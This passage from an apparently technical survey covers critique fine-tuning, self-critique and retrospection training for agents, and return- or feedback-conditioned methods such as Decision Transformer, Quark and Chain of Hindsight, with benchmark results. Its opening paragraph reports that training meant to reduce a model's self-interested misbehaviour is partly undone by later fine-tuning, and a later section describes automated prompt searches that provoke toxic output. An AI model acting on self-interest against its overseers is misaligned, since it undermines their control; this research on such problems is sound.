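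De la Fuente and Conmy found a partial remedy in a larger setting, where they trained Qwen3-32B on Claude-written responses meant to reduce self-interested misbehaviour. Mixing in the model's own answers to unrelated prompts restored most of the lost GPQA accuracy and kept the new behaviour. Training on those answers afterwards instead also restored the accuracy but eroded the behaviour. In a longer test of the same kind, harmless further SFT undid up to 88% of the improvement in one model and up to 39% in another that had first been trained on synthetic documents about the intended values. Each figure comes from a single run, and GPQA was their main measure of capability. The erosion is unsurprising because the SFT loss has no term for behaviour absent from the current data.

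## Critique fine-tuning: learning to judge a response

CFT trains a model to produce judgements of responses, whereas SFT can use judgements only to prepare its data. Wang, Yue and Chen introduced the method in January 2025. They argued that students learn by copying good answers, but also by finding faults in answers and working out how to fix them. They also had a practical reason for the method, because pretraining already exposes strong base models to a great deal of mathematical reasoning. Imitating more answers therefore adds little, and imitating unreliable ones can make the models worse.

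### The critiques and the training

The questions came from WebInstruct, a dataset drawn from educational and quiz websites. About 65% of it is mathematics, and the rest covers subjects such as business, physics and chemistry. Language models had extracted and tidied the answers, with no check on whether they were right. Wang, Yue and Chen took 50,000 questions with their answers and asked GPT-4o to explain briefly whether each answer was correct and to end with a verdict. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct. (Wang, Yue and Chen also describe more than half of the same sample as wrong, and they don't reconcile the two figures.)

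In one example, a student's answer about cell division includes the claim that mitosis helps produce eggs and sperm. GPT-4o's critique approves most of the answer, but explains that eggs and sperm come from a different process, meiosis, and concludes that the answer is wrong. The training loss covers only the critique's tokens.

Wang, Yue and Chen compared CFT with SFT on three other sets of 50,000 examples. The first contained the raw WebInstruct answers, the second contained only answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, and the third contained new answers that GPT-4o wrote to the questions in the raw set. Each run made one pass through its data, or about 98 updates of 512 examples each.

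### Results in mathematics and beyond

The table gives average scores over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Before training | SFT, raw answers | SFT, answers GPT-4o approved | SFT, answers GPT-4o wrote | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

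Qwen2.5-7B's score fell 17 points after training on the raw answers but rose 11 points after training on critiques of the same answers. CFT beat the best SFT variant for each of the three models, by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points.

CFT also did better than SFT with questions from two other datasets. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques of MetaMathQA answers gave an average score of 53.3, against 37.5 for SFT on the answers. With NuminaMath, the averages were 53.2 for CFT and 47.3 for SFT. CFT had an advantage in these comparisons, because GPT-4o wrote the critiques but not the answers.

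Wang, Yue and Chen chose which checkpoint of each model to report by its score on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH. MATH is also one of the six benchmarks in the average, so this choice somewhat inflates the MATH scores for both SFT and CFT. Without the MATH column, CFT still leads the best SFT variant by 2.1 points on DeepSeek-Math-7B, 9.0 on Qwen2.5-7B and 6.6 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The overlap is a design flaw, but it explains little of CFT's lead. Individual benchmarks are less reliable than the averages. AIME24, for instance, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points.

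The comparison with RL used SimpleRL, an open replication of the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CFT averaged 50.2 on five benchmarks, compared with 50.9 for SimpleRL and 48.9 for a version of SimpleRL with no initial imitation stage. CFT took 8 GPU-hours and each RL run took 1,152, but the CFT figure excludes the compute GPT-4o needed to write 50,000 critiques. CFT is a low-compute way to use a strong model that already exists, whereas RL without the imitation stage needs no teacher.

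Outside mathematics, CFT's advantage over SFT varies by test. On IFEval, under strict scoring, CFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 26.6% to 33.5%, but the SFT variants reached 31.5% to 32.8%, so critiques added almost nothing. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation scored out of 10, CFT raised the model from 4.79 to 6.49, while the best SFT variant reached 5.41. GPT-4o's prose style can't fully explain this gain, because the model trained on GPT-4o's answers scored only 5.38.

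### How training on critiques can change answers

CFT trains $\pi_\theta(c \mid x, o)$, and the benchmarks test $\pi_\theta(o \mid x)$, which receives no direct gradient. Training on critiques still changes the answers, because the same weights produce both. If a small training step of size $\eta$ raises the log-probability of a critique $c$, it also changes the log-probability of any response $o'$ to the same prompt, by roughly

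$$\eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o' \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, o)$$

Each gradient is a direction in the space of weights, and the product is positive when the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. CFT improves a model's answers if the product tends to be larger for good responses than for bad ones. The objective doesn't require this, so why CFT helps still needs to be explained.

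Training a model to critique responses can change how it writes them. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui et al., 2026) points out that the loss on a critique also changes how the network processes the masked response before it. The model uses the same weights when it writes its own response.

It is less clear what the model learns from critiques that helps it write responses. It may learn to represent whether a step is correct, and then use that representation as it writes. Or the critiques may contain so many worked solutions that CFT is effectively SFT. If $c$ includes the steps of a good response, the two gradients in the product will agree. The benefit may also come from GPT-4o's knowledge, with the form of the critique mattering little.

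The lead might also come from length, since a longer target gives the model more tokens to learn from. Wang, Yue and Chen tested this by selecting critiques about as long as ordinary SFT examples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 55.2 after training on these, compared with 57.1 for the full set of critiques and 50.4 for SFT on GPT-4o's answers. Length therefore accounts for at most about two points of the 6.7-point lead. The experiment does not test the other explanations, because the shorter critiques can also contain a solution and also come from GPT-4o.

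### Worked solutions inside the critiques

Some of the critiques contain solutions. The one about mitosis supplies the missing fact, and another example in the same paper works through the quadratic formula line by line. But on all three base models, CFT beat SFT on GPT-4o's own answers, which gave the model 50,000 complete solutions from the same teacher. If only the solutions mattered, SFT should have done at least as well as CFT.

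This argument has a gap, because SFT may do harm that hides the value of the solutions. SFT on GPT-4o's answers lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 85.4 to 77.4. Wang, Yue and Chen also found that adding 50,000 examples from AceMath, a high-quality SFT dataset, to CFT lowered the average score from 57.1 to 54.8 when they mixed the two kinds of data and to 51.6 when they ran SFT after CFT. A solution might help more inside a critique because the model can learn from it without adopting the writer's way of answering a bare question.

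Wang, Nie and colleagues made a more closely matched comparison in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (June 2025). They trained models on critiques of solutions to a single problem about finding the wind speed that exerts a given pressure on a sail. Ten open models each wrote ten solutions, and seven commercial models critiqued all 100, which left 600 critiques after filtering. For SFT, the same commercial models wrote solutions to the problem, and the researchers kept 600 correct ones. They also ran SFT on the full dataset of 40,900 examples that the problem came from, and took results for one-problem RL from an earlier study.

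| Model | Before training | SFT, one problem | SFT, full dataset | RL, one problem | CFT, one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 | 18.5 | 22.2 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 15.4 | 16.5 | 19.0 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 22.9 | 28.9 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 25.8 | – | 36.0 |

Wang, Nie and colleagues also fixed some faults in the original design by choosing checkpoints on MATH problems outside MATH-500 and averaging scores on the small competition benchmarks over 32 runs. CFT on one problem took about 5 GPU-hours, while RL needed more than 120 to reach a similar score on MATH-500.

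Other researchers had evaluated the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B more carefully and measured 32.2 instead of 27.3. Against that baseline, CFT's gain falls from 14.9 points to 10.0. The headline result also comes from the best of four problems. Critiques of the other three took the same model to between 36.3 and 38.7. All four still beat one-problem SFT by a wide margin.

Six hundred solutions to one problem about wind cannot teach a model much mathematics, with or without critiques, so the gain must come mostly from making the model use abilities it already had. The results on logic puzzles fit this explanation. Training on critiques of one time arithmetic problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on DisambiguationQA, a test of resolving ambiguous references, from 5.0% to 28.3%. That was more than the 24.2% it reached after training on critiques of a problem from DisambiguationQA itself. Because the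 starting score was so low, the model may also have been learning to give its answer in a form the scoring program could read.

Qwen models seem to improve unusually easily in this way. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 4.2 points in mathematics. Wang, Nie and colleagues cite a finding that RL with random or incorrect rewards substantially improved Qwen2.5-Math but did not help Llama or OLMo, another open model family. A large gain on Qwen is therefore weak evidence that the content of the training data caused it. The comparison with SFT is better evidence because both methods started from the same model, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from critiques helping and how much from SFT doing harm.

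### Training without a stronger teacher

In the original study, Wang, Yue and Chen replaced the WebInstruct answers with solutions written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they were training. The average score fell only from 57.1 to 55.1. This shows that CFT doesn't need an outside source of responses. GPT-4o still wrote the critiques, so the experiment doesn't test how much the teacher contributes. Training on critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave worse results.

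Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, trained a reasoning model on its own critiques instead of a teacher's. In self-critique fine-tuning, the model answers a mathematics problem, then criticises its answer at length and gives a final answer. If the final answer is correct, even if the original was wrong, the researchers keep the critique and train the model to predict it. They compared this with training on the model's own correct responses (RFT, which they call self-distillation), using the same number of examples for each method. The scores are averages over two years of AIME problems, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

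| Model | Before training | RFT | Self-critique fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 47.2 | 46.1 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 |

Self-critique did better than RFT on every model, but its gains over the untrained models are much smaller than in the original CFT study and close to zero at 1.5 billion parameters. The score of 61.7 is also probably too high, because it comes from the best of seven mixtures that Wang, Song and colleagues compared on the test sets. The mixtures combined critiques that corrected wrong responses with critiques that confirmed right ones. The other six scored between 60.2 and 60.8, and at those scores the lead over RFT would be one or two points.

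The much stronger DeepSeek-R1 also wrote critiques for the 7B model. Training on them raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 55.6% to 60.2%, the same score it reached with its own critiques. The stronger teacher thus added nothing to the accuracy of a single attempt, but it raised the chance of at least one success in sixteen attempts from 86.7% to 90.0%. However, the model's own critiques contained outside information, because the filter used the correct answers and every critique that passed it included a solution.

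The same paper reports the clearest failure of CFT. When Wang, Song and colleagues trained the 7B model on the original WebInstruct critiques, its AIME 2024 score fell from 55.6% to 44.8%. They attribute the drop to the critiques' short reasoning, which conflicts with the long reasoning the model had learned. CFT evidently can change how a model answers even though it never trains on an answer, so it is not safe to add to every model. Wang, Nie and colleagues also had mixed results on models that already reasoned well, and Luo and colleagues saw CFT collapse when the feedback was brief.

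Light and colleagues dropped both the teacher and the filter. Their method, retrospection-only fine-tuning, trains coding agents, which are models that solve a task over many steps by reading files, editing them and running commands. Qwen3.5-4B first attempts to fix a fault in a real software project. It then reads a record of the attempt and the test results, and writes four short accounts of the attempt. The model is told to identify a decision that mattered, the evidence for or against it, a correction if one is needed, and the circumstances in which the lesson applies. The loss is computed only on the accounts and the model's reasoning before each one. The updated model then makes new attempts without any account in its input.

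After 20 updates, the model solved 49.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 44.2%. GRPO reached 48.0% after 40 updates, which is six fewer tasks, so the two methods scored about the same. On SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, the model started at 23.9%. Light and colleagues report a final score of 26.8% in their abstract but 29.0% in the body of the paper. They report 25.3% for GRPO. The larger Qwen3.5-9B solved 58.8% of SWE-bench Verified with their method and 55.8% with GRPO.

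They then withheld the final test results from the model as it wrote its accounts, and it again scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The model could still see the output of any tests it had run during the attempt. But it had no teacher, answer key or final verdict, so very little outside knowledge remains to explain the gain. GPT-4o's knowledge may well have enlarged the effect in the original study, but a similar effect can occur without a stronger model.

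In the same paper, Light and colleagues make a bolder claim with weaker support, that the method can teach a model tasks on which all 64 of its earlier attempts had failed. After 40 updates on one such task, the model succeeded 1.75% of the time, and on another, 3.29%. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has more than a one-in-four chance of failing 64 times in a row, so the model may have been able to solve these tasks occasionally before training.

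### Whether the model learns to judge

If CFT works by teaching a model to recognise correct steps, the training should favour correct steps over incorrect ones. To test this, Light and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra label each step in recorded attempts from the untrained model as correct or incorrect, then measured how each step's probability had changed after ten updates. With retrospection-only training, 32.4% of correct steps had become more likely, against 21.2% of incorrect ones. With GRPO, the figures were 44.1% and 45.3%. Retrospection-only training therefore showed the selective pattern that the gradient product would have to show. However, the labels are only one model's judgements, and most steps of both kinds became less likely, which means the model had generally moved away from its old behaviour.

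In related work on RL, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to verify its own answers improves its problem-solving, but training it to solve problems does not improve its verification. This suggests that models learn something from judging answers that they don't learn from producing them. But a model can verify an answer by solving the problem again, so training in verification may include a lot of practice in solving.

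Other results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. If CFT improved the model's judgement, checking its own work should improve its answers, but Wang, Yue and Chen found that it did not. With slightly randomised sampling, their CFT model scored 78.8% on MATH when it answered directly. It scored 77.2% when it criticised and revised its answer in one pass, and 77.9% when it used a separate critique step and tried again up to eight times. The model sometimes accepted its own errors and sometimes rejected correct solutions.

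The critiques need not be sound, either. In the training example that Wang, Nie and colleagues print for the wind problem, the solution gives a speed of 12 miles per hour. The critique miscalculates 1,728 × 4 ÷ 256 as 32 instead of 27 and calls the solution completely correct. The right speed is about 12.7 miles per hour. One bad example among 600 is weak evidence, but critiques of this problem gave the best results of the four.

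Wang, Song and colleagues also found that judging and answering improved by different amounts. They gave the 7B model a weaker model's answers to AIME 2024, 23.3% of which were correct, and asked it to criticise and correct them. The 7B model raised the share of correct answers to 33.3% after training on its own critiques, and to 40.0% after training on DeepSeek-R1's. The two versions were equally good at solving the problems directly. The 6.7-point difference amounts to two problems, so it is only a hint that models equally good at solving problems can differ in how well they judge answers.

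### Explaining an error against correcting it

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the explanations. The researchers trained agents for airline and retail customer service, and for WebShop, a simulated online store. The agent attempted each task, and an expert model, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed every action. For each wrong action, the expert wrote a critique and a corrected action. The researchers left the wrong action in the agent's input, added a message that it was wrong, and trained the agent to produce the critique, the corrected action or both.

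| Task and model | Before training | Correction only | Critique only | Critique, then correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| Customer service, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| Customer service, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Customer service, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
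| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 |

Training on critiques alone beats training on corrections alone in all eight settings, by an average of 5.0 points. The gap is 17.7 points in one setting and averages 3.1 in the other seven. This is the best independent support for the claim that models learn more from critiques than from answers, and it comes from newer models and a different kind of task. This study does not repeat the original comparison in mathematics, nor do those by Light and colleagues and by Wang, Song and colleagues.

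The experiment also counts against the idea that CFT works by teaching models to detect errors. Because the added message already stated that the agent's action was wrong, the agent practised explaining errors without having to find them, yet it still improved.

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues do not rule out that the critiques worked by conveying the right action. The expert could see the reference solution to each customer-service task, and a critique that names the rule an agent broke may come close to stating what the agent should have done. When the researchers hid the reference information from the expert, success after training on critiques and corrections fell by an average of 7.5 points across the three smaller models. In every run, the agents also learned to imitate their own correct actions, at a tenth of the normal weight, so no run used critiques alone. Gemma 4 31B improved from criticising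 itself, which again suggests that the critic doesn't have to be stronger than the learner, but it also had the reference information.

A result from Light and colleagues suggests that the content of the text matters. They asked their model to write, after each success, how it could have solved the task more directly. The agent trained on these accounts used 11.7% fewer tokens and 13.1% fewer turns than the agent trained on the usual ones, though neither objective rewarded short attempts. In another test, they doubled the weight of one kind of sentence for one update. Doing this for corrections raised the solve rate on 64 training problems from 50.6% to 54.4%, and doing it for evidence raised the rate to 54.2%. Training on a description of better behaviour seems to make that behaviour more likely, even when the description contains no example to copy.

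### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive test would keep the questions and responses fixed and vary only the training target. For each flawed response, one writer would produce a critique and a correct solution of equal length. The critique would locate and explain the fault without giving the correction or the answer, and the solution would not mention the response. Researchers would train one copy of a model on the critiques, another on the solutions (with the flawed response still in the input) and a third on both, then test how well each copy answers new questions directly.

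If training on critiques alone worked as well as training on critiques and worked solutions together, the solutions would be unnecessary, and there would be a much stronger case that CFT improves the model's representations of correctness. If training on the solutions alone worked as well, CFT's results would be explained by SFT on an unusual kind of prompt. Repeating the experiment with the model writing its own training data, without access to the answers, would measure how much the teacher's knowledge adds.

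The test would also need a control that pairs each response with a critique of a different response to the same question. These critiques would have the right style, vocabulary and subject, but their judgements would not fit the responses they were paired with. A model that improved as much from them as from matching critiques could not be learning to judge. The researchers should also run this control on at least one model family other than Qwen, because Qwen models improve readily under almost any training.

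## Conditioning on scores, labels and comments before 2025

The FCP paper appeared in 2025, but the method descends from earlier ones that label each sample with its outcome, train the model on all the samples with the label in the input, and then ask the model for the best outcome. Failures are useful training data because a response labeled 2 out of 10 shows the model what a response with that score looks like. Over the years, the label changed more than any other part of the method, from a number to a special token and then to a sentence.

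### Asking for a return

Conditioning on scores began in reinforcement learning for agents that act over many steps, where the total reward from an attempt is called the return. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed giving the agent the desired reward as an input instead of having it predict the reward. For any stretch of past behaviour, the training procedure calculates how much reward the agent collected and how long it took, then trains the network to repeat those actions when given those two figures as a command. A trial of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches. After training, the user can command more reward in less time than the agent has ever achieved, relying on the network to generalise.

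*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to fixed datasets, using the transformer architecture on which language models are built. Its model predicts the next action from a sequence of past states, past actions and returns still to be earned. The paper reported results that matched or exceeded those of the best comparable methods on Atari games and two other groups of tasks. *RvS* (2021) then placed many such methods in one framework, where the label can be a return or a goal to reach.

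The loss is cross-entropy on the action $a$, given the state $s$ and the return $g$ of the whole attempt. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the policy that it converges to with unlimited data:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the policy that collected the data. This is the Bayes' rule reweighting from the toy case, with the return in place of the comment.

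### The lucky gamble

The formula favours actions that often came before the requested return, which are not always the actions with the best average return. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a game that has three actions. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles with negative averages, and one of them pays 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5.

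Suppose the dataset holds 100 attempts at each action. The safe action produces 100 returns of 1, and the gamble that can return 1 does so 50 times. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$. More data doesn't help, because the gambles that lost carry a different label and so don't affect what the model does when asked for 1.

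When Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on this game, its best average return was −0.02, while a method that estimates the average value of each action reached the maximum of 1. They also tested a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which the player wins by building a 128 tile. The Decision Transformer won 57% of games at best, and the value-based method won 70%. Increasing the data twentyfold, to 5 million frames, did not improve the Decision Transformer.

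Their remedy, ESPER, sorts attempts into groups so that knowing an attempt's group gives no information about how chance events turned out. It then changes each attempt's label to its group's average return. In the gambling game, the safe action keeps its label of 1, the gamble gets −2.5, and a request for 1 always produces the safe action. ESPER won 81% of the 2048 games. But it needs a reasonably good model of how the environment behaves, and its training is sensitive to settings.

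In single-turn language tasks, luck usually enters through the grading. The reviewer in the toy case called response C correct one time in ten, and the model still gave C 11% of the time when asked for "correct". On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns full marks a quarter of the time. Averaging several independent reviews of the same response would remove the reviewer's luck, much as ESPER's group averages do, but it would not identify lucky guesses.

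### When asking for a high return works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning works under three conditions. The data must include attempts that achieved the requested return. The environment must be nearly deterministic, so that an action almost always has the same result. And the target must go down as the agent collects reward, so that it always equals the amount still to be earned. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the shortfall then satisfies

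$$\text{target} - \text{average return achieved} \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $\epsilon$ is the largest chance that an action has an unusual result, and $\alpha$ is the smallest share of attempts, from any starting point, that hit the target. If $\epsilon$ is zero and the target is the best return possible, the policy is optimal. But a little chance can be enough to ruin the guarantee. With $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ both at 1%, the bound for a single step is 1.02, which is more than the whole reward at stake. When success is that rare in the data, most of the successes may be flukes.

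Choosing a lower target return doesn't always help. In another of their examples, a good action returns 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one returns 1 with probability 0.1 (these figures come from one choice of their variable $\epsilon$). The policy that collected the data chose the good action only 10% of the time. Successes with the good action and successes with the bad action therefore each make up 9% of all attempts, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 chooses the two actions equally often and averages 0.5. Always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Conditioning on 0, the only other return in the data, gives a worse result.

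Even in a deterministic task, meeting the first condition can take a very large number of attempts. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed one in which the number needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. They also simulated a point moving on a plane towards a goal surrounded by a ring of penalties. Random movement that reached the goal usually spent too long in the ring to earn a positive return. The data therefore held few attempts with a positive return, if any, and the return-conditioned methods never learned to earn one. The same methods did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal.

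Return conditioning also has trouble combining the good parts of different attempts. One attempt may begin well and end badly, while another passes through the same midpoint and ends well. Dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the states that can follow it, can join the two good halves. A return-conditioned model generally can't, because each label describes a whole attempt. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the method's central limitation and covers variants designed to reduce it, such as QDT and Elastic DT.

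Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that dynamic programming usually performed best on the standard datasets they tried, by the widest margins in mazes. Return conditioning did well on 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen, where the data was good but sparse. They also compared return conditioning with imitating only the highest-scoring attempts, the counterpart of RFT, and obtained similar guarantees for both. As with RFT and the FCP, the choice depends on how much a model can learn from the poor attempts.

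Researchers continued to use the idea after these criticisms, but in a narrower role. The tutorial *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as ongoing research that has succeeded mostly with transformers and fixed datasets. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a form in which the label lists a separate return for each objective.

Language models avoid some of these problems if a whole response counts as one action, because there are then no separate attempts to join. Training still requires good examples, and a high score can still be due to luck.

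### Quark: reward tokens and repeated sampling

Lu, Welleck and colleagues adapted the method to language models in *Quark* (2022), partly to reduce toxic output. Quark samples responses from the model, scores them with a reward function and sorts them into bands from worst to best. It then puts a special token for the band in front of each response and trains the model on all of them, with a KL penalty that keeps it near the original model. Next, it uses the top band's token to sample new responses, adds them to the pool and sorts the whole pool again.

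The repetition deals with the shortage of good examples. The top band always holds the best responses so far, so its token comes to represent better responses as the model improves.

A reward token still records only a response's rank. Later methods kept Quark's cycle of sampling and labelling but put more information in the label. The FCP, for example, also has a stage in which the model generates new responses and learns from new comments on them.

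### Labels in pretraining

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) moved the labels to the beginning of training. Developers normally train a model to imitate internet text and correct its behaviour afterwards. Korbak and colleagues argued that a model does not easily forget what it learned in pretraining, but that filtering out all the bad text would weaken the model. Their alternative, conditional training, keeps the bad text and labels it as bad.

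An automatic scorer rates every sentence, or every line of code. A token meaning "good" goes before each one that passes a threshold, and a token meaning "bad" goes before the rest. About 1% of sentences get no token, so that the model can also handle unmarked text. Unlike the comment in an FCP record, the token is not masked, so the model learns to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad as well as its content. At deployment, the program supplies the "good" token and prevents the model from generating the "bad" one.

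Korbak and colleagues trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens each. They used three tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and following Python's style guide. They compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining, filtering, and three other objectives that reduce the influence of bad text or penalise it.

Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the model's output thirteenfold, from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Filtering also performed well and gave the best results on code style. But it damaged general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks, measured by how far the model's predictions were from those of the much larger GPT-3 or its coding version. Conditional training roughly matched ordinary pretraining on tests of language understanding but was worse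 at writing correct programs.

The same scorers that labelled the training data also graded the output, so these results partly measure how well a model learned those scorers' idiosyncrasies. In a more demanding test, another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would provoke bad output. On toxicity and personal information, the conditionally trained model's scores were up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. The conditionally trained model's scores were still rising after the tenth round, so the labels made the bad behaviour harder to provoke but did not remove it.

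Korbak and colleagues also tested adding the labels later in pretraining. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with feedback throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with feedback only in the second half, and 0.0023 with feedback only in the last tenth. They conclude that it is better to learn good behaviour from the start than to unlearn bad behaviour. The comparison may slightly disadvantage late labelling, because adding new tokens to a trained model's vocabulary made it worse for about the first 100 million tokens of further training, and the shortest runs lasted only about 300 million.

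Google used a version of the method for PaLM 2, a much larger model released in 2023. Google added control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data, and Korbak and colleagues report that this worked well against toxicity.

### SteerLM: several labels at once

In *SteerLM* (2023), Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA replaced a single quality label with ratings for several attributes, including helpfulness, humour, creativity and toxicity. They first trained a model on human ratings to predict these attributes, then used it to rate a larger collection of conversations. They trained a second model to produce each response from the prompt and the response's ratings. At deployment, the user sets the ratings, and so can ask for a response that is both helpful and funny, which a single label doesn't allow.

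Conditioning on more attributes makes the data requirement harder to meet. A dataset may contain many funny responses and many accurate ones but few that are both, so a model asked for both has to generalise. Attribute ratings were also used to train reward models, which score responses for reinforcement learning. NVIDIA later published HelpSteer2 (2024), a set of attribute ratings intended mainly for this purpose.

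### Chain of Hindsight: two responses in one sequence

All of these methods label each response separately. *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2024) puts a worse and a better response in the same record. For a request to explain neural networks to a child, the record holds the question, the comment "a bad answer is", the less popular response, the comment "a good answer is" and the more popular response. The training loss covers the responses but not the comments. Because the model can read the first response as it predicts the second, it may learn what makes one better than the other. At deployment, the only comment in the prompt is the favourable one.

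Two responses to one question are often similar, so with this layout the model can lower its loss by copying the first into the second. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues randomly hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens from the model during training.

They trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on three sets of human preferences between pairs of responses. They then asked 75 people to compare its output with that of models trained in other ways, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on human preferences and then optimises the language model against it. The table gives the average share of comparisons each side won; the rest were ties.

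| Chain of Hindsight against | Summaries: won | Summaries: lost | Dialogue: won | Dialogue: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.5% | 19.9% | 49.5% | 15.2% |
| SFT | 44.0% | 28.2% | 39.4% | 19.1% |
| SFT with a penalty on bad responses | 61.7% | 21.4% | 56.0% | 13.9% |
| SFT with one label per response | 42.3% | 29.6% | 36.8% | 22.1% |
| RLHF | 45.3% | 30.8% | 36.9% | 23.4% |

Chain of Hindsight beat every alternative. Directly penalising bad responses did more harm than good, which supports labelling them instead. The simpler method of giving each response one label performed about as well as RLHF. Labels may be that effective, but the RLHF baseline may also have been weak. Liu and colleagues tuned the baseline themselves, and reinforcement learning was hard to get working at this scale. Korbak and colleagues, for example, left it out of their comparison because their own runs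 were not competitive.

It is less clear how much the language contributes. When Liu and colleagues reduced the comments to a plain good or bad, the model still beat RLHF on summaries, by 42.4% to 32.1%. In a direct comparison, the version with fuller comments won 15.1% of the time, lost 10.6%, and tied in nearly three-quarters of cases. The fuller comments were also templates, filled in from the same preferences, and could not describe a particular fault, so the experiment can't show what a real critique would add.

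Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than SFT on small models and outperformed it only as model size increased. Its training records are also long, so training takes more compute. Liu and colleagues described Korbak and colleagues' method as similar to a chain of length one. The FCP later used that length too, with free text instead of templates.

### Keeping the comment or dropping it

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues had already used free-text comments in a different way in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), which developed imitation learning from language feedback. The model writes a response, a person comments on it, and the model writes several revisions based on the comment. The researchers then choose the revision that best incorporates the comment and run SFT on the original prompt and that revision, leaving out the first response and the comment.

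For the list-flattening function, training would pair the repaired code with the original request, without the comment. The model can then improve without a comment at deployment, but only if it could already use the comment to improve the code. Anything in the comment that doesn't affect the revision is lost, and a mistaken comment can leave a worse answer in the training data with no record of its source.

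ALT, which Lloret and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the comment in the input while the model learns to produce the response. Tayal and colleagues say this lets the model learn an explicit connection between criticism and correction. It also lets the user steer the model with new comments. But the model may come to depend on having a comment, and Tayal and colleagues warn that it may learn to obey criticism even when the criticism is wrong. For example, it might rewrite a working function after being wrongly told that the function fails on nested lists.

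Both choices have successors. The FCP keeps the comment, and self-distillation drops it, but without having to write a revision first.

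## The feedback-conditional policy: learning the response from the feedback it received

In September 2025, Luo and colleagues presented the feedback-conditional policy (FCP) as an alternative to using rewards. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, formulated the "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Luo and colleagues reply that the essential part of reinforcement learning is interaction with an environment. They argue that robots and game-playing programs needed a numerical reward, but language models can already read comments.

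### What a score leaves out

The paper's main objection to scores is that they lose information. In its example, two different critiques both become 0.8. Many judges are language models that write out their reasoning before scoring, and the training program then discards the reasoning.

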